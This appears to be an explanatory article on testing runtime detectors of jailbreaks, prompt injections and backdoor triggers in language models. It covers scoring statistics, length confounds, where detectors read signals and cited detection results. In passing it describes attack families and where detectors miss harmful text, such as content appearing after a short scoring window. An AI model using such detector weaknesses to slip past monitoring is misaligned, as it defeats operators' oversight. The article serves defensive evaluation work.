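# Fixed-length evaluation of attack detectors on attacked and benign language model outputs

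## What a runtime attack detector does and what the test measures

A runtime attack detector is a program that scores a language model's input, internal state or output while the model is in use, and raises an alarm when it suspects an attack. Operators use the alarm to stop a response, replace it with a refusal or send the conversation for review. A fixed-length evaluation measures how well the detector distinguishes attacks from ordinary use. The evaluator collects responses the model generated under attack and responses to harmless inputs, cuts them all to the same number of tokens, and counts the alarms in each group.

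Tokens are the words or pieces of words in which a language model processes text. The model generates them one at a time. At each step it computes a number (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and a function known as softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The software picks a token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the next step starts from the longer text. Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole response as a product over these steps. For an input x and a response of m tokens, o₁ to oₘ:

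P(o₁, …, oₘ | x) = p(o₁ | x) × p(o₂ | x, o₁) × … × p(oₘ | x, o₁, …, oₘ₋₁)

The input x appears in every factor, so an attack that changes x can affect the probabilities at any position in the response. Candogan and colleagues report that the input's influence is stronger at earlier positions.

### The attacks

Four kinds of attack come up again and again in work on detectors:

- A jailbreak is a prompt with which a user tries to get round the restrictions on a model's output, for example its training to refuse dangerous requests.
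- A direct prompt injection is a set of instructions that the user adds to the prompt to override instructions with higher authority, such as those of the application's developer.
- An indirect prompt injection is a set of instructions that a third party places in material the model will process, such as a web page or an email.
- A backdoor trigger is a word, phrase or style that sets off behaviour which an attacker planted earlier, by tampering with the model's training data or weights.

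These definitions follow NIST (2025), the US standards agency, which treats jailbreaks and direct injections as attacks by the system's primary user. OWASP, a software security non-profit, instead counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in its guide *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, so two published detection rates "for prompt injection" may cover different attacks. In an indirect injection, the user's message may be innocent and the user is often the victim, so the label "attacked" has to apply to everything in the model's context.

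### Where a detector can read a signal

The earliest place a detector can look for an attack is the prompt. Some early detectors computed the prompt's perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) note in *SoK*, a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks, that this works only against attacks that append unreadable strings of characters.

A model's internal state can also carry a signal of an attack after the model has processed the prompt but before it produces a token. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) describes a detector that uses this signal. Each layer of a language model passes a long vector of numbers, the hidden state, to the next. The detector takes the hidden states at the last token of the prompt and measures how much the vector changes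 from each layer to the next. It compares each change with the average change on 200 clean examples, dimension by dimension, and gives most weight to dimensions that hardly vary on clean inputs. This produces one anomaly value per layer. The detector then combines these values into a single score using a Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between the layers' values.

Across four models, this detector flagged 92% to 100% of role-play jailbreaks of the "Do Anything Now" type and 65.5% to 99% of jailbreaks with machine-optimized suffixes. Because it is a prompt-stage detector, which decides before the model produces any output tokens, cutting the responses to a fixed length would not change its scores. The detection rates are evidence that attacks disturb the model's state before it answers, but they do not show how much signal the answer itself contains.

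Detectors can also use token probabilities. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) observed in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* that models often give their most likely first token a lower probability after a jailbreak than after a benign prompt. Their simplest detector raises an alarm when this probability, the first-token confidence, falls below a threshold. An improved version puts a short affirmative instruction such as "You are a good Assistant" before the user's query and flattens the probabilities before taking the maximum.

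First-token confidence is a borderline case between the stages, because the model computes it at the end of its pass over the prompt, before the software picks a token. Candogan and colleagues take the 50 largest logits at each of the first five output positions, convert them to negative log-probabilities, and train a classifier on the resulting 250 numbers. From the second position onwards, these values depend on tokens the model has already generated, so this is an output-stage detector with a built-in fixed length of five tokens.

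A detector can also read the model's internal activations while the model writes. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on these activations. A probe multiplies the activations at each token by a set of learned weights, adds a constant and converts the sum to a probability that the exchange is harmful. During training, the researchers averaged the probe's output over a sliding window of tokens, because a single token with an unusually high activation could otherwise cause a whole harmless sequence to be flagged as harmful. The model already computes the activations to write its response, so running the probe takes very little extra computation.

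The last kind of detector, an output classifier, is a separate model that reads the response, either once it is complete or as it is generated. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes one that gives a probability of "unsafe" at every response token, with the prompt as context. It raises an alarm when the probability reaches 0.975 at one token or 0.70 at two tokens in a row. Checking the output is useful because some harm is not visible in the request. The report's example is a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns into a synthesis route after several paragraphs.

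Some products cover more than one of these places. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a streaming guard with one component that classifies the prompt and another that classifies each generated token. To evaluate the output stage, an evaluator has to record the two components' alarms separately, or alarms on the prompt will count as detections in the response.

### Score, threshold and error rates

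All these methods can be described as assigning each response a number, called the score, and raising an alarm when the score is above a set value, called the threshold. By convention, a higher score means more suspicion. For first-token confidence, a lower value means more suspicion, so the evaluator has to reverse its sign before comparing it with other scores.

Suppose a detector scores 100 attacked responses and 100 benign ones at one threshold. An attacked response here is any response to an input that contains an attack, even if the attack failed. The counts below are invented.

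| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked responses | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign responses | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The detection rate, or true positive rate (TPR), is the share of attacked responses that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign responses that it flags, here 5 out of 100, or 5%. Neither rate means much without the other, because lowering the threshold can raise both but never lower either. A detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%, but its false positive rate is also 100%.

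AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, describes the scores without reference to any single threshold. It is the probability that a random attacked response scores higher than a random benign one. With 100 responses in each group there are 10,000 possible pairs:

AUROC = (pairs in which the attacked response scores higher + half of the tied pairs) / 10,000

An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is what random guessing would give. The table records only which side of the threshold each score fell on, so it limits the AUROC to a range. The 80 flagged attacked responses all outscore the 95 unflagged benign ones, so at least 7,600 of the 10,000 pairs are in the right order. The 5 flagged benign responses all outscore the 20 unflagged attacked ones, so at least 100 pairs are in the wrong order. The AUROC must therefore lie between 0.76 and 0.99. Detectors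 with the same AUROC can also have quite different detection rates at an FPR of 5%, or at the much lower FPRs that busy services need.

AUROC values below 0.5 are possible and informative. Chen and colleagues tested plain first-token confidence against AutoDAN, an attack that evolves readable jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm. The AUROC was 0.89 on Llama2-7B and 0.17 on Vicuna-7B, where the attack usually made the first token more probable than it was after benign prompts. Reversing the sign of the score would raise the Vicuna result to 0.83 but lower the Llama2 result to 0.11. Someone running the detector would need attacked examples to know which sign to use, so the direction of the score has to be settled before the test. The improved version of the method reached 0.96 on Llama2 and 0.80 on Vicuna with its direction unchanged.

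### The steps of the test

The steps below outline the fixed-length test. L is the scoring length, the number of output tokens the detector gets for every response.

1. Generate responses to attacked inputs and to benign inputs, with the same model and the same sampling settings. A response with fewer than L tokens cannot enter the test as it stands.
2. Keep the first L tokens of each response and drop the rest.
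3. Compute one score per response from those tokens, or from the internal signals recorded over them.
4. Set the threshold on a calibration set, a group of benign responses of the same length that serves no other purpose. For a target FPR of 5%, this is the value that 5% of the calibration scores exceed.
5. Apply the threshold to attacked and benign responses that had no part in the earlier steps, and count the alarms in each attack type and in the benign group.

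Cutting every text at the same point has a precedent in watermark detection, which aims to recognise text carrying a statistical mark from the model that wrote it. *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (2025) reports accuracy on the first T tokens of every text for a range of T, and accuracy rose sharply with T for nearly all the detectors compared. Attack scores may also shift with length, which is the main reason for holding length constant.

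Step 3 takes some care with detectors that produce a value at every token. Taking the maximum over L tokens is simple, but it can misrepresent a detector whose real alarm rule is more complicated. For the HaloGuard rule, with pₜ as the probability of "unsafe" at token t, a faithful single score is the largest value over the L tokens of

max(pₜ − 0.975, min(pₜ₋₁, pₜ) − 0.70)

where the second term applies from the second token on. This reaches zero exactly when the published rule would have fired. Moving the threshold away from zero then gives a stricter or looser version of the same rule, and the evaluator can compute an AUROC from it.

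Keeping steps 4 and 5 separate matters because a threshold is fitted to the data used to choose it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of prompt-injection detectors for AI agents, chose thresholds for an FPR of 1% on the same benign set it used for evaluation, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors. A threshold chosen on separate data can still miss its target FPR. Min and colleagues aimed for 10% but measured average rates of 12.5 to 15.7% in their backdoor tests.

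### What a result covers

A result from this test might be that, given the first 100 tokens, the detector flags 80% of attacked responses and 5% of benign ones. This shows how well the score separates the two groups at that length, for that model and those attacks. The result can change with length. *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a detector for models that fill in many positions of a response in parallel. On LLaDA-8B, its detection rate for plainly harmful requests fell from 0.82 at 64 tokens to 0.32 at 512, with the threshold recalibrated at each length. Models that write token by token may well behave differently, but for both kinds of model, a detection rate is incomplete without the length L at which it was measured.

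The test does not measure when the alarm fires. Suppose L is 200 and the HaloGuard rule fires at token 5 in one response and at token 195 in another. Each counts as one detection, although in the second case a user reading the text as it appears has already seen nearly all of it. Lenin and colleagues treat late alarms as a separate kind of error, alongside alarms on an opening that would have continued harmlessly. Measuring either error requires tracking the score through the response.

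A detection also does not mean that the detector prevented harm, because many attacks fail at the model. Wang and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only if the guardrail lets the exchange through and the model produces harmful content. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, ran about 6,000 prompts through seven open models and had a language model judge whether each response complied with a malicious intent. About 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious, but only 3.66% of the 41,944 responses were judged harmful. Even if all the harmful responses came from prompts labeled malicious, roughly 93% of the responses to those prompts were harmless. The prompts were mostly stock injections and blunt harmful requests, so stronger attacks would presumably succeed more often.

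Readers therefore need to know what a detector is supposed to flag. An output classifier trained to find harmful text should not flag refusals. If 60 of 100 attacked responses are refusals and the classifier flags the other 40, its detection rate in this test is 40%, even though it did what it was trained to do. Candogan and colleagues avoided this problem by including only successful attacks in their attacked set. Their detection rates therefore describe a narrower group of responses, and readers cannot compare them with rates that include failed attacks without first separating the successful attacks from the failed ones.

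## Why every response is scored at the same length

Attacked and benign responses often differ in length. A model that refuses usually stops after a sentence or two, while one that complies with a request for instructions may write several hundred tokens. Many detectors combine a value from every token into one score, so the number of tokens can change the score even if no single token looks suspicious. Length is then a confound, a property other than the attack that differs between the two groups and affects the result. Scoring the same number of tokens in every response removes this confound.

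### An example with an uninformative detector

Suppose a detector assigns 0.02 to every token and scores a response by adding up the values. An evaluator tests it on ten attacks and ten benign prompts. Six of the attacks succeed and four end in a refusal. The response lengths below are invented.

| Responses | Number | Tokens in each | Sum | Average | Sum over first 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
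| Attacked, model complies | 6 | 400 | 8.0 | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| Attacked, model refuses | 4 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| Benign | 10 | 150 | 3.0 | 0.02 | 0.8 |

At a threshold of 5, the sum flags six of the ten attacked responses and none of the benign ones. The detection rate is therefore 60% at a false positive rate of 0%, even though the detector carries no information about attacks. The AUROC is 0.60, because the attacked response has the higher score in 60 of the 100 pairs. These figures reflect only how many attacks succeeded. The AUROC would be 1 if all ten had succeeded and 0 if the model had refused all ten.

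Every token has the same value, so all twenty responses have the same average and the same sum over the first 40 tokens. Both measures give an AUROC of 0.5, which is correct for this detector. With real detectors, token values vary, so an average over the whole response is no longer a substitute for scoring a fixed length.

### Sums, averages and maxima

Suppose the token values vary around a mean μ with standard deviation σ, independently of one another. For a response of L tokens:

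- the sum has mean Lμ and standard deviation σ√L;
- the average has mean μ and standard deviation σ/√L.

The sum grows in proportion to L, and dividing by L removes this growth. But an average over few tokens is noisier than an average over many, so short and long responses are still not comparable.

This noise can produce false detections. In an example where μ = 0 and σ = 1 for both groups, the detector again carries no information. The benign responses have 400 tokens each, so their averages have a standard deviation of 0.05. The attacked responses are refusals of 25 tokens, so their averages have a standard deviation of 0.2. If the averages are normally distributed, a threshold of 0.082 gives a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%, but about 34% of the attacked responses also exceed it. The AUROC stays at 0.5 because short responses land far below the mean as often as far above it. An evaluator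 who reported only the detection rate at 5% FPR would wrongly conclude that the detector works.

Unequal lengths can also make a detector miss a real signal. Suppose the benign responses have 25 tokens, the attacked ones have 400, and the attack raises the mean token value by 0.2. The noisy averages of the short benign responses raise the threshold to 0.33, and the detector flags about 0.5% of the attacked responses. With 400 tokens in both groups, the threshold would be 0.082 and the detection rate about 99%.

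Real token values are not independent. A suspicious phrase raises several neighbouring values at once, so the noise usually shrinks more slowly than these formulas predict. The typical value may also change along the response. If a score fades with position, as Candogan and colleagues found for the input's influence, a long response will have a lower average than a short one even without noise. Cutting both responses at L ensures that their averages cover the same positions.

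Detectors that raise an alarm on a single token depend on length in another way, because every extra token is another chance to cross the threshold. If each benign token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crossing it, independently of the others, about 2% of 20-token responses will trigger a false alarm, compared with 33% of 400-token responses. The false positive rate of such a detector is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the benign responses.

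### A length sweep on diffusion models

A model that writes token by token generates the token that ends its response, so it is hard to change only the length. Length is easier to isolate in a masked diffusion model, which starts from a response of L placeholders, called masks, and fills them in over many steps. The operator sets L before generation and can run the same prompts at several lengths. *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* reports such a sweep on LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B.

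At each masked position, the researchers added up the probabilities the model gives to 36 tokens typical of refusals, such as "sorry", and separately to 32 typical of compliance, such as "sure". They took the logarithm of the ratio between the two totals and summed these logarithms over all masked positions. The table shows the result for benign prompts.

| Benign baseline | L = 64 | L = 512 | Change |
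|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B, sum | 70.3 | 260.1 | × 3.7 |
| LLaDA-8B, per token | 1.10 | 0.51 | × 0.46 |
| Dream-7B, sum | 154.1 | 1,653.6 | × 10.7 |
| Dream-7B, per token | 2.41 | 3.23 | × 1.34 |

If the value per token had stayed constant, the sum would have grown eightfold from 64 to 512 tokens. It grew less on LLaDA-8B, where the value per token fell by slightly more than half, and more on Dream-7B, where it rose by a third. For both models, a threshold set on the sums at 64 tokens would be far too low at 512.

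The paper recommends the per-token form whenever lengths differ, on the grounds that a threshold calibrated at one length then remains valid at another. That seems optimistic for LLaDA-8B, given how far its per-token baseline moved. In the sweep, recalibrating at every length kept the realized false positive rate between 9% and 12%, against a target of 10%. At a single fixed L, summing and averaging give the same AUROC, because dividing every score by the same number doesn't change their order.

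All four per-token values equal the sum divided by L, which suggests that the researchers read the score at the prompt stage, while every position was still masked. The point about sums also applies to outputs because it is arithmetic, but the per-token drift may not, so an evaluator has to measure it for each detector.

### Evidence from predicting wrong answers

Research on uncertainty in language models deals with a related task, predicting which of a model's answers are wrong. As in attack detection, a score has to separate two groups of responses that often differ in length. The results below, from this research, show how much a length difference can contribute to an AUROC and how to remove that contribution.

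In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) used the number of generated tokens as a score, counting longer answers as more likely to be wrong. They tested it alongside a dozen other methods on three reasoning models and four sets of 1,000 questions. Length alone reached an AUROC of 68.6%. They then sorted the answers into ten bins by token count and averaged the AUROCs from each bin, weighted by bin size. This lowered the AUROC for length alone to 52.4%. The table shows how some of the other scores changed.

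| Score | AUROC, all answers (%) | Change with length controlled (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 68.6 | −16.2 |
| TokUR (five passes with varied weights) | 69.6 | −9.4 |
| Feature-Gaps (trained on labelled answers) | 68.8 | −5.5 |
| Maximum entropy | 67.7 | −5.0 |
| Average entropy | 67.3 | −1.5 |
| U-Lens (the paper's own method) | 71.1 | −1.8 |

Entropy measures how widely the model's probabilities are spread over possible next tokens. Controlling for length lowered the AUROC of maximum entropy more than three times as much as that of average entropy, which fits the argument about maxima above. TokUR was the strongest existing method on the full set of answers, but it fell behind average entropy, which takes much less compute, once length was controlled. On one of the three models, Magistral 1.1, the control instead raised the U-Lens AUROC from 65.7% to 68.3%, so differences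 in length had been obscuring part of its signal.

*UMAS* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) measures the uncertainty of a group of cooperating language models from the log-probability of each response, which is a sum over its tokens. Each additional token has a probability below one and so lowers the total. In a worked example, a response that solves a problem in a few lines has a log-probability of −59.67, and a much longer, meandering one has −262.37. The difference reflects both the number of tokens and the model's confidence in each, and we cannot separate the two effects from the totals alone.

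The researchers controlled for length in several ways across 20 combinations of task, model and system. Computing the AUROC within length quartiles lowered their method's AUROC from 74.47% to 69.26% and cut its lead over the best competing method from 11.95 to 8.20 points. Every method scored lower except perplexity, which already averages over tokens. Rebuilding their score from per-token averages gave an AUROC of 69.96%. By either correction, length accounted for about five points of the original AUROC. The researchers also added their score to a logistic regression that predicts correctness from length. This raised the regression's AUROC by 5.56 points on average, and the gain was statistically significant in 14 of the 20 combinations. The same test would work for an attack detector if the regression predicted whether a response was attacked instead of whether it was correct.

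Length can also bias an evaluation through its labels. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) examined the programs that grade answers as right or wrong. If a grader's errors are unrelated to the score under test, they add noise and at worst pull the AUROC towards 0.5. But if the grader and the score both depend on length, the grader's errors correlate with the score and bias the AUROC. The paper compared seven graders on four models and four datasets. Length alone was a competitive predictor of wrong answers under graders based on word overlap or text similarity, but it ranked last under graders that use a language model as judge, which agreed best with human annotators.

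The distortion can be large. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 on one dataset with labels from a word-overlap measure, and 0.584 with labels from a language model.

A fixed-length attack test labels a response "attacked" based on its input, so it needs no grader and this bias cannot arise. The bias returns when the evaluator separates successful attacks from failed ones. A grader that mistakes long, evasive answers for compliance will label them as successes. A summed score will also rank these answers high because they are long, so the detector will appear good at finding successful attacks.

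Length can predict errors even when grading is not biased by length. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) graded answers by exact match, which is insensitive to length, and length alone still predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.965 on one benchmark. How well it predicted them varied with the format of the answers, so an AUROC for length from one dataset is a poor guide to another, and evaluators need to measure it on their own responses.

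### The length-only baseline

Evaluators can use the token count of each complete response as its score and compute the AUROC before cutting any responses. This AUROC shows how well a detector could do on the uncut responses by counting tokens. A value well below 0.5 is as much of a warning as one well above it, because it means attacked responses are consistently shorter.

Braun and colleagues also give an example in which the length-only baseline supports the detector. In a side experiment, they built a score to distinguish responses that game a stated grading metric from honest responses to the same tasks. On types of gaming not used to build it, the score reached an AUROC of 91% to 97% on three models, while length alone reached 59% to 61%, so length could account for only a small part of the result. If the two numbers had been close, the experiment would have shown little about gaming.

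The case for using length as a signal is weaker for attacks than for wrong answers, where a long chain of reasoning may mean that the question was hard. Successful jailbreaks may produce longer answers, but whether attacked responses are longer than benign ones overall depends on how many attacks succeed and which benign prompts the evaluator picked, as the uninformative detector showed. Attackers can also change the difference by asking for a short answer. In addition, a runtime detector often has to decide before the response is complete, when its final length is unknown.

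### Ways to equalize length

Each way of equalizing length changes what the test measures. Truncating responses at L tokens tests the detector only on their openings. If harmful content starts at token 300 and L is 100, the detector cannot find it. The evaluator should generate the full response before truncating it, because judging whether the attack succeeded and running the length-only baseline both require the complete text.

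If a detector's value at each token depends only on that token and earlier ones, the evaluator can score the full response once and keep the first L values. A classifier that processes the whole text at once has to run again on the shortened text, which may break off mid-sentence and be unlike anything in its training data. Other scores can't be computed if truncation removes a token they depend on. Braun and colleagues, for example, compute part of their score at the marker that ends the model's reasoning, which may come after the first L tokens.

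Dropping responses shorter than L is the easiest way to handle them, but it removes refusals and so selects for successful attacks. In the example of ten attacks, L = 100 would drop the four refusals. Suppose a detector flags five of the six successful attacks and one of the four refusals. Its detection rate is 60% on all ten attacks and 83% on the six that remain. Candogan and colleagues deliberately tested only successful attacks, but a minimum length imposes a similar restriction as a side effect. It also distorts comparisons between attack families, because families that fail more often lose more responses.

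The minimum length also removes short factual answers and any mistaken refusals of harmless questions from the benign group, and those refusals may be the benign responses most likely to cause false alarms. A report should therefore state how many responses the minimum length removed from the benign group and from each attack family. Padding short responses with blank tokens would keep them in the test, but a detector could respond to the blanks, which would reveal the original length.

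Another option is to force the model to keep writing. The software sets the probability of the end token to zero until the response has L tokens, so no response drops out. However, the model would not have produced the text after the natural end in normal use. That text may repeat itself, drift to another topic or, after a refusal, begin to comply. If a 40-token refusal is stretched to 200 tokens, 80% of what the detector scores is artificial, while none of a 200-token benign answer is. The detector may then separate the groups by how odd the forced text is. Althoubi cites related work by Ghosal and colleagues in which pushing a reasoning model past its natural stopping point made its answers more varied and less accurate.

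Length matching keeps responses whole by pairing each attacked response with a benign one of nearly the same length and discarding any response without a match. Short refusals will have few benign matches, mostly terse factual answers, so the pairs may differ in topic and style. The matched benign set also no longer resembles ordinary use, so its false positive rate does not predict the rate in service. Lengths still vary between pairs, and a single threshold treats the noisy averages from short responses the same as the stable averages from long ones.

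Braun and colleagues and Li and colleagues stratified by length, sorting complete responses into length bins and comparing attacked with benign responses within each bin. Length still varies within a bin, which is presumably why length alone scored 52.4% even with ten bins. Narrower bins would reduce this variation but hold fewer responses each. Li and colleagues used 200 questions per dataset, so each of their quartiles held about 50. AUROC can't be computed for a bin with only attacked responses, which is likely to occur among the shortest responses if nearly all of them are refusals.

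Regression can correct for length without bins, either by estimating how the score changes with length and removing that trend, or by adding length as a second predictor. The result depends on the assumed shape of the trend. Althoubi notes that Vashurin and colleagues proposed such a correction after finding that scores can depend on length even when divided by it, and that they warned a straight line may not fit multi-step reasoning.

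Truncating responses to L tokens is the simplest choice for the main result, provided L is small enough that few responses are shorter. A stratified AUROC on the complete responses is a useful addition because it includes the tokens that truncation discards.

### What else to hold constant

Equal length is of little use if attacked and benign responses come from different set-ups. The following settings should be the same for both groups:

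- The model version. A provider may update a hosted model between two runs, and the new version may refuse in different words or at a different length. Braun and colleagues pinned the exact revision of each model they tested.
- The system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. It is part of the input and can affect every token. An instruction to be brief would also shorten the responses.
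- The temperature and other sampling settings. A higher temperature makes the software pick improbable tokens more often, which raises any score based on how improbable the text is.
- The token limit. It has to lie well above L, or the evaluator cannot tell finished responses from interrupted ones. Braun and colleagues allowed 32,768 or 65,536 tokens depending on the model and excluded answers that still ran into the limit.
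- The reasoning mode, for models that can write out their reasoning before answering. The count of L tokens also has to start at the same place in every response, either at the first token of the reasoning or at the first token of the answer.

Turning on a model's reasoning mode can reverse what a score predicts. Althoubi compared the same 8-billion-parameter model with reasoning on and off. A higher log-probability of the answer predicted a correct answer when reasoning was off, but an error when it was on.

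Diffusion models have another setting, the number of positions they fill in as one block. In *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, the detection rate for one attack on Dream-7B rose from 16% with blocks of 32 tokens to 94% with blocks of 256, at the same response length. The researchers used the same detector and recalibrated its thresholds for each block size.

Requesting a setting does not guarantee that it takes effect. Althoubi describes an earlier study by Bahuguna in which a hosted model's provider accepted an instruction to switch the reasoning mode but ignored it, so the outputs were identical either way. Comparing the outputs of a few prompts with the setting on and off catches this before the main test.

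## How many tokens to score

A larger scoring length L gives the detector more evidence but delays its decision. In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured Llama-3.1-8B writing 45 tokens per second with their jailbreak defence running. At that speed, the model takes 1.4 seconds to write 64 tokens and 11.4 seconds to write 512. If the text is streamed to users, they can see all 512 tokens before a detector with L = 512 decides. How much the extra tokens help depends on where in the response the signal lies.

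### An idealized case

Suppose a detector gives every token a value, and the values are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Their mean is 0 in benign responses and 0.1 in attacked ones. The score is the average over the first L tokens, which has a standard deviation of 1/√L. The two groups' mean scores are therefore 0.1√L standard deviations apart, so quadrupling L doubles the separation.

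For a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%, the threshold has to lie 1.645 standard deviations above the benign mean. The detection rate (TPR) is then

TPR = Φ(0.1√L − 1.645)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

| L | Separation | AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 128 | 1.13 | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 256 | 1.60 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
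| 512 | 2.26 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.47 |

A detection rate of 90% at 5% FPR would take about 860 tokens with a shift of 0.1 per token, but only about 215 with a shift of 0.2. A better score can therefore save far more time than a small change in L.

Both assumptions behind these numbers fail for real responses. Neighbouring values are usually correlated. If the correlation is 0.5 between neighbours and halves with each further token, an average over 512 tokens is as precise as one over 171 independent tokens, and the TPR at L = 512 drops from 0.73 to 0.37.

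The signal may also be uneven across tokens. If the shift of 0.1 affects only the first 64 tokens, the TPR of a plain average falls from 0.20 at L = 64 to 0.11 at L = 256 and 0.09 at L = 512, because the average includes later tokens that add only noise. The best detector for 512 tokens would do at least as well as the best detector for 64, since it could discard the later tokens.

Which pattern applies depends on what the detector looks for. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces the FineHarm dataset. A language model marked the harmful sentences in each response, and the researchers labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful. About a third of the words in harmful responses have this label, and they are spread roughly evenly from beginning to end. This even spread fits the idealized case, at least for a detector of harmful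 content. Candogan and colleagues found that the input's influence, however, fades with position.

### Two diffusion models with opposite trends

*Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* reports that detection rose with length on Dream-7B but fell on LLaDA-8B. The detector raises an alarm if any of three signals crosses its own threshold. One is the ratio of refusal to compliance probabilities before the model has filled in any position. The other two measure how fast the model's predictions change early in generation. The target FPR was 10% at every length.

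| Response length | LLaDA-8B, direct harmful requests | Dream-7B, DIJA attack |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 128 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 256 | 0.58 | not reported |
| 512 | 0.32 | 0.94 |

DIJA is a template attack, which places pieces of harmful text in the response area and leaves gaps for the model to fill.

The researchers attribute the fall on LLaDA-8B to how weakly the model separates harmful from benign requests before it writes anything. They measured this separation with Fisher's discriminant ratio, the squared distance between the two group means divided by the sum of their variances. It was about 33 for LLaDA-8B and 140 for Dream-7B. They argue that on LLaDA-8B the detector has to rely on the initial ratio, which loses power as the model spreads its refusal probability over more positions.

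This is plausible, but the sweep does not test it. The two columns show different attacks, so the models may differ less than the table suggests. The paper also states that the AUROC held up across lengths and only the detection rate at the threshold fell. But it reports an AUROC of 0.777 for the initial ratio on LLaDA-8B at 256 tokens, compared with at least 0.86 at 128 tokens in its main results. The ranking of the prompts seems to have got worse, as well as the position of the threshold.

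A diffusion model produces a different response for each L. A model that writes token by token produces the same first 64 tokens whether the evaluator cuts at 64 or at 512, so the evaluator can score one response at every L. The LLaDA-8B result is a reason to check whether detection also falls with length in token-by-token models, but we can't use it to estimate the size of any drop.

### Detection over the first 32 steps

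Dang and colleagues measured detection at several points in the output of models that write token by token. Their score uses attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. The entropy of these weights is high when the model spreads its attention widely. The score compares the entropy over the latest eight positions with the entropy at the end of the prompt and accumulates the difference from step to step.

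The researchers switched off the defence and only recorded the signals. Each of three models wrote up to 32 tokens in reply to each of 650 jailbreak prompts from seven attack families and 550 benign prompts. The benign prompts came from XSTest and OKTest, two collections of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A detector could raise an alarm at any of 32 decision steps. For each model and score, the researchers chose one threshold that at most 5% of the benign training responses crossed at any step, then measured detection on held-out prompts. The table shows the percentage of attack prompts with at least one alarm by each step, averaged over models and attack families.

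| Score | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 4 | Step 8 | Step 16 | Step 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated attention score | 41.8 | 48.3 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 73.1 | 77.3 |
| Plain attention entropy | 36.0 | 39.2 | 45.5 | 60.9 | 68.1 | 75.1 |
| Entropy of next-token probabilities | 4.9 | 7.2 | 8.2 | 9.3 | 10.8 | 16.0 |

On the held-out XSTest and OKTest prompts together, the accumulated score raised a false alarm within 32 steps in 4.36% of responses, compared with 5.09% for plain attention entropy.

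Step 1 comes before the first output token, so the first column is a prompt-stage result. More than half of the accumulated score's detections came at this step. The next three steps added 23 percentage points, and the remaining 28 added only 12. The evidence came early in this experiment, unlike in the idealized case.

The two attention scores are 19 points apart at step 4 but almost equal at step 32. Testing only at about 30 tokens would have made them look equally good, although one clearly detects attacks earlier.

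Unlike six separate fixed-length tests, these horizons share one threshold and a cumulative count, so the detection rate cannot fall from one column to the next the way it did on LLaDA-8B. The threshold has to allow for false alarms over all 32 steps, so a detector built to decide at step 4 could use a lower one and would probably catch more attacks by then.

The figures in the first row also use a score whose direction the researchers had aligned. In the original version, where a larger value triggers the alarm, detection stayed near zero at every horizon. As with first-token confidence, the direction has to be chosen before the test.

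### Why checking at every token changes the test

Every further check is another chance of a false alarm. With 32 independent checks at 5% each, the probability of at least one is

1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81

To keep the total false alarm rate at 5%, each check could have a rate of only 0.16%. For a normally distributed score, this would raise the threshold from 1.645 to about 2.95 standard deviations above the benign mean.

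Successive scores of a real detector overlap heavily, so the total false-alarm rate is usually below 81%. If the scores tend to rise and fall together, the rate is between 5% and 81%, and the evaluator has to measure it. Correlation does not remove the problem, however. In the idealized case, suppose a detector compares its running average after every token with the 5% threshold for that number of tokens. By the law of the iterated logarithm, it will eventually raise a false alarm on every benign response that goes on long enough.

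Li, Sheng and colleagues tested classifiers trained on complete responses in two ways. They applied each classifier either once, at the end of the response, or after every token, with an alarm raised after k positive results. They chose k between 1 and 10 using validation data. For a classifier based on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B, switching from one check to a check after every token raised the FPR from 6.7% to 36.8% and the detection rate for harmful responses from 92.3% to 98.4%.

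The researchers blame a mismatch between training and use, since they hadn't trained the classifier on unfinished text. Their own monitor's results support this. It uses the same base model and counting rule for stopping, but they trained it on single-token labels, and it had an FPR of 2.3% and a detection rate of 97.2%. Repeated checking may still account for part of the rise in the older classifier. The experiment can't separate the two causes because the prefixes were both unfamiliar and numerous.

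### Three ways to control false alarms

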